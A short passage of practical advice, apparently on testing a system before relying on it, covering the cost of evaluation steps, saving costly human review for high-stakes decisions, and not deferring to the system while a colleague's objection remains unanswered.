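Steps 3 to 6 need about 50 replies, which would cost around $3 at the price Leysen and colleagues paid per review. Steps 7 and 8 cost far more because they take up people's time, so the team should save them for decisions where a mistake would be expensive. If the system passes every test but a knowledgeable colleague has an objection nobody can answer, the team shouldn't defer to the system yet. The team could start with a small version of whichever experiment would be cheaper to abandon.
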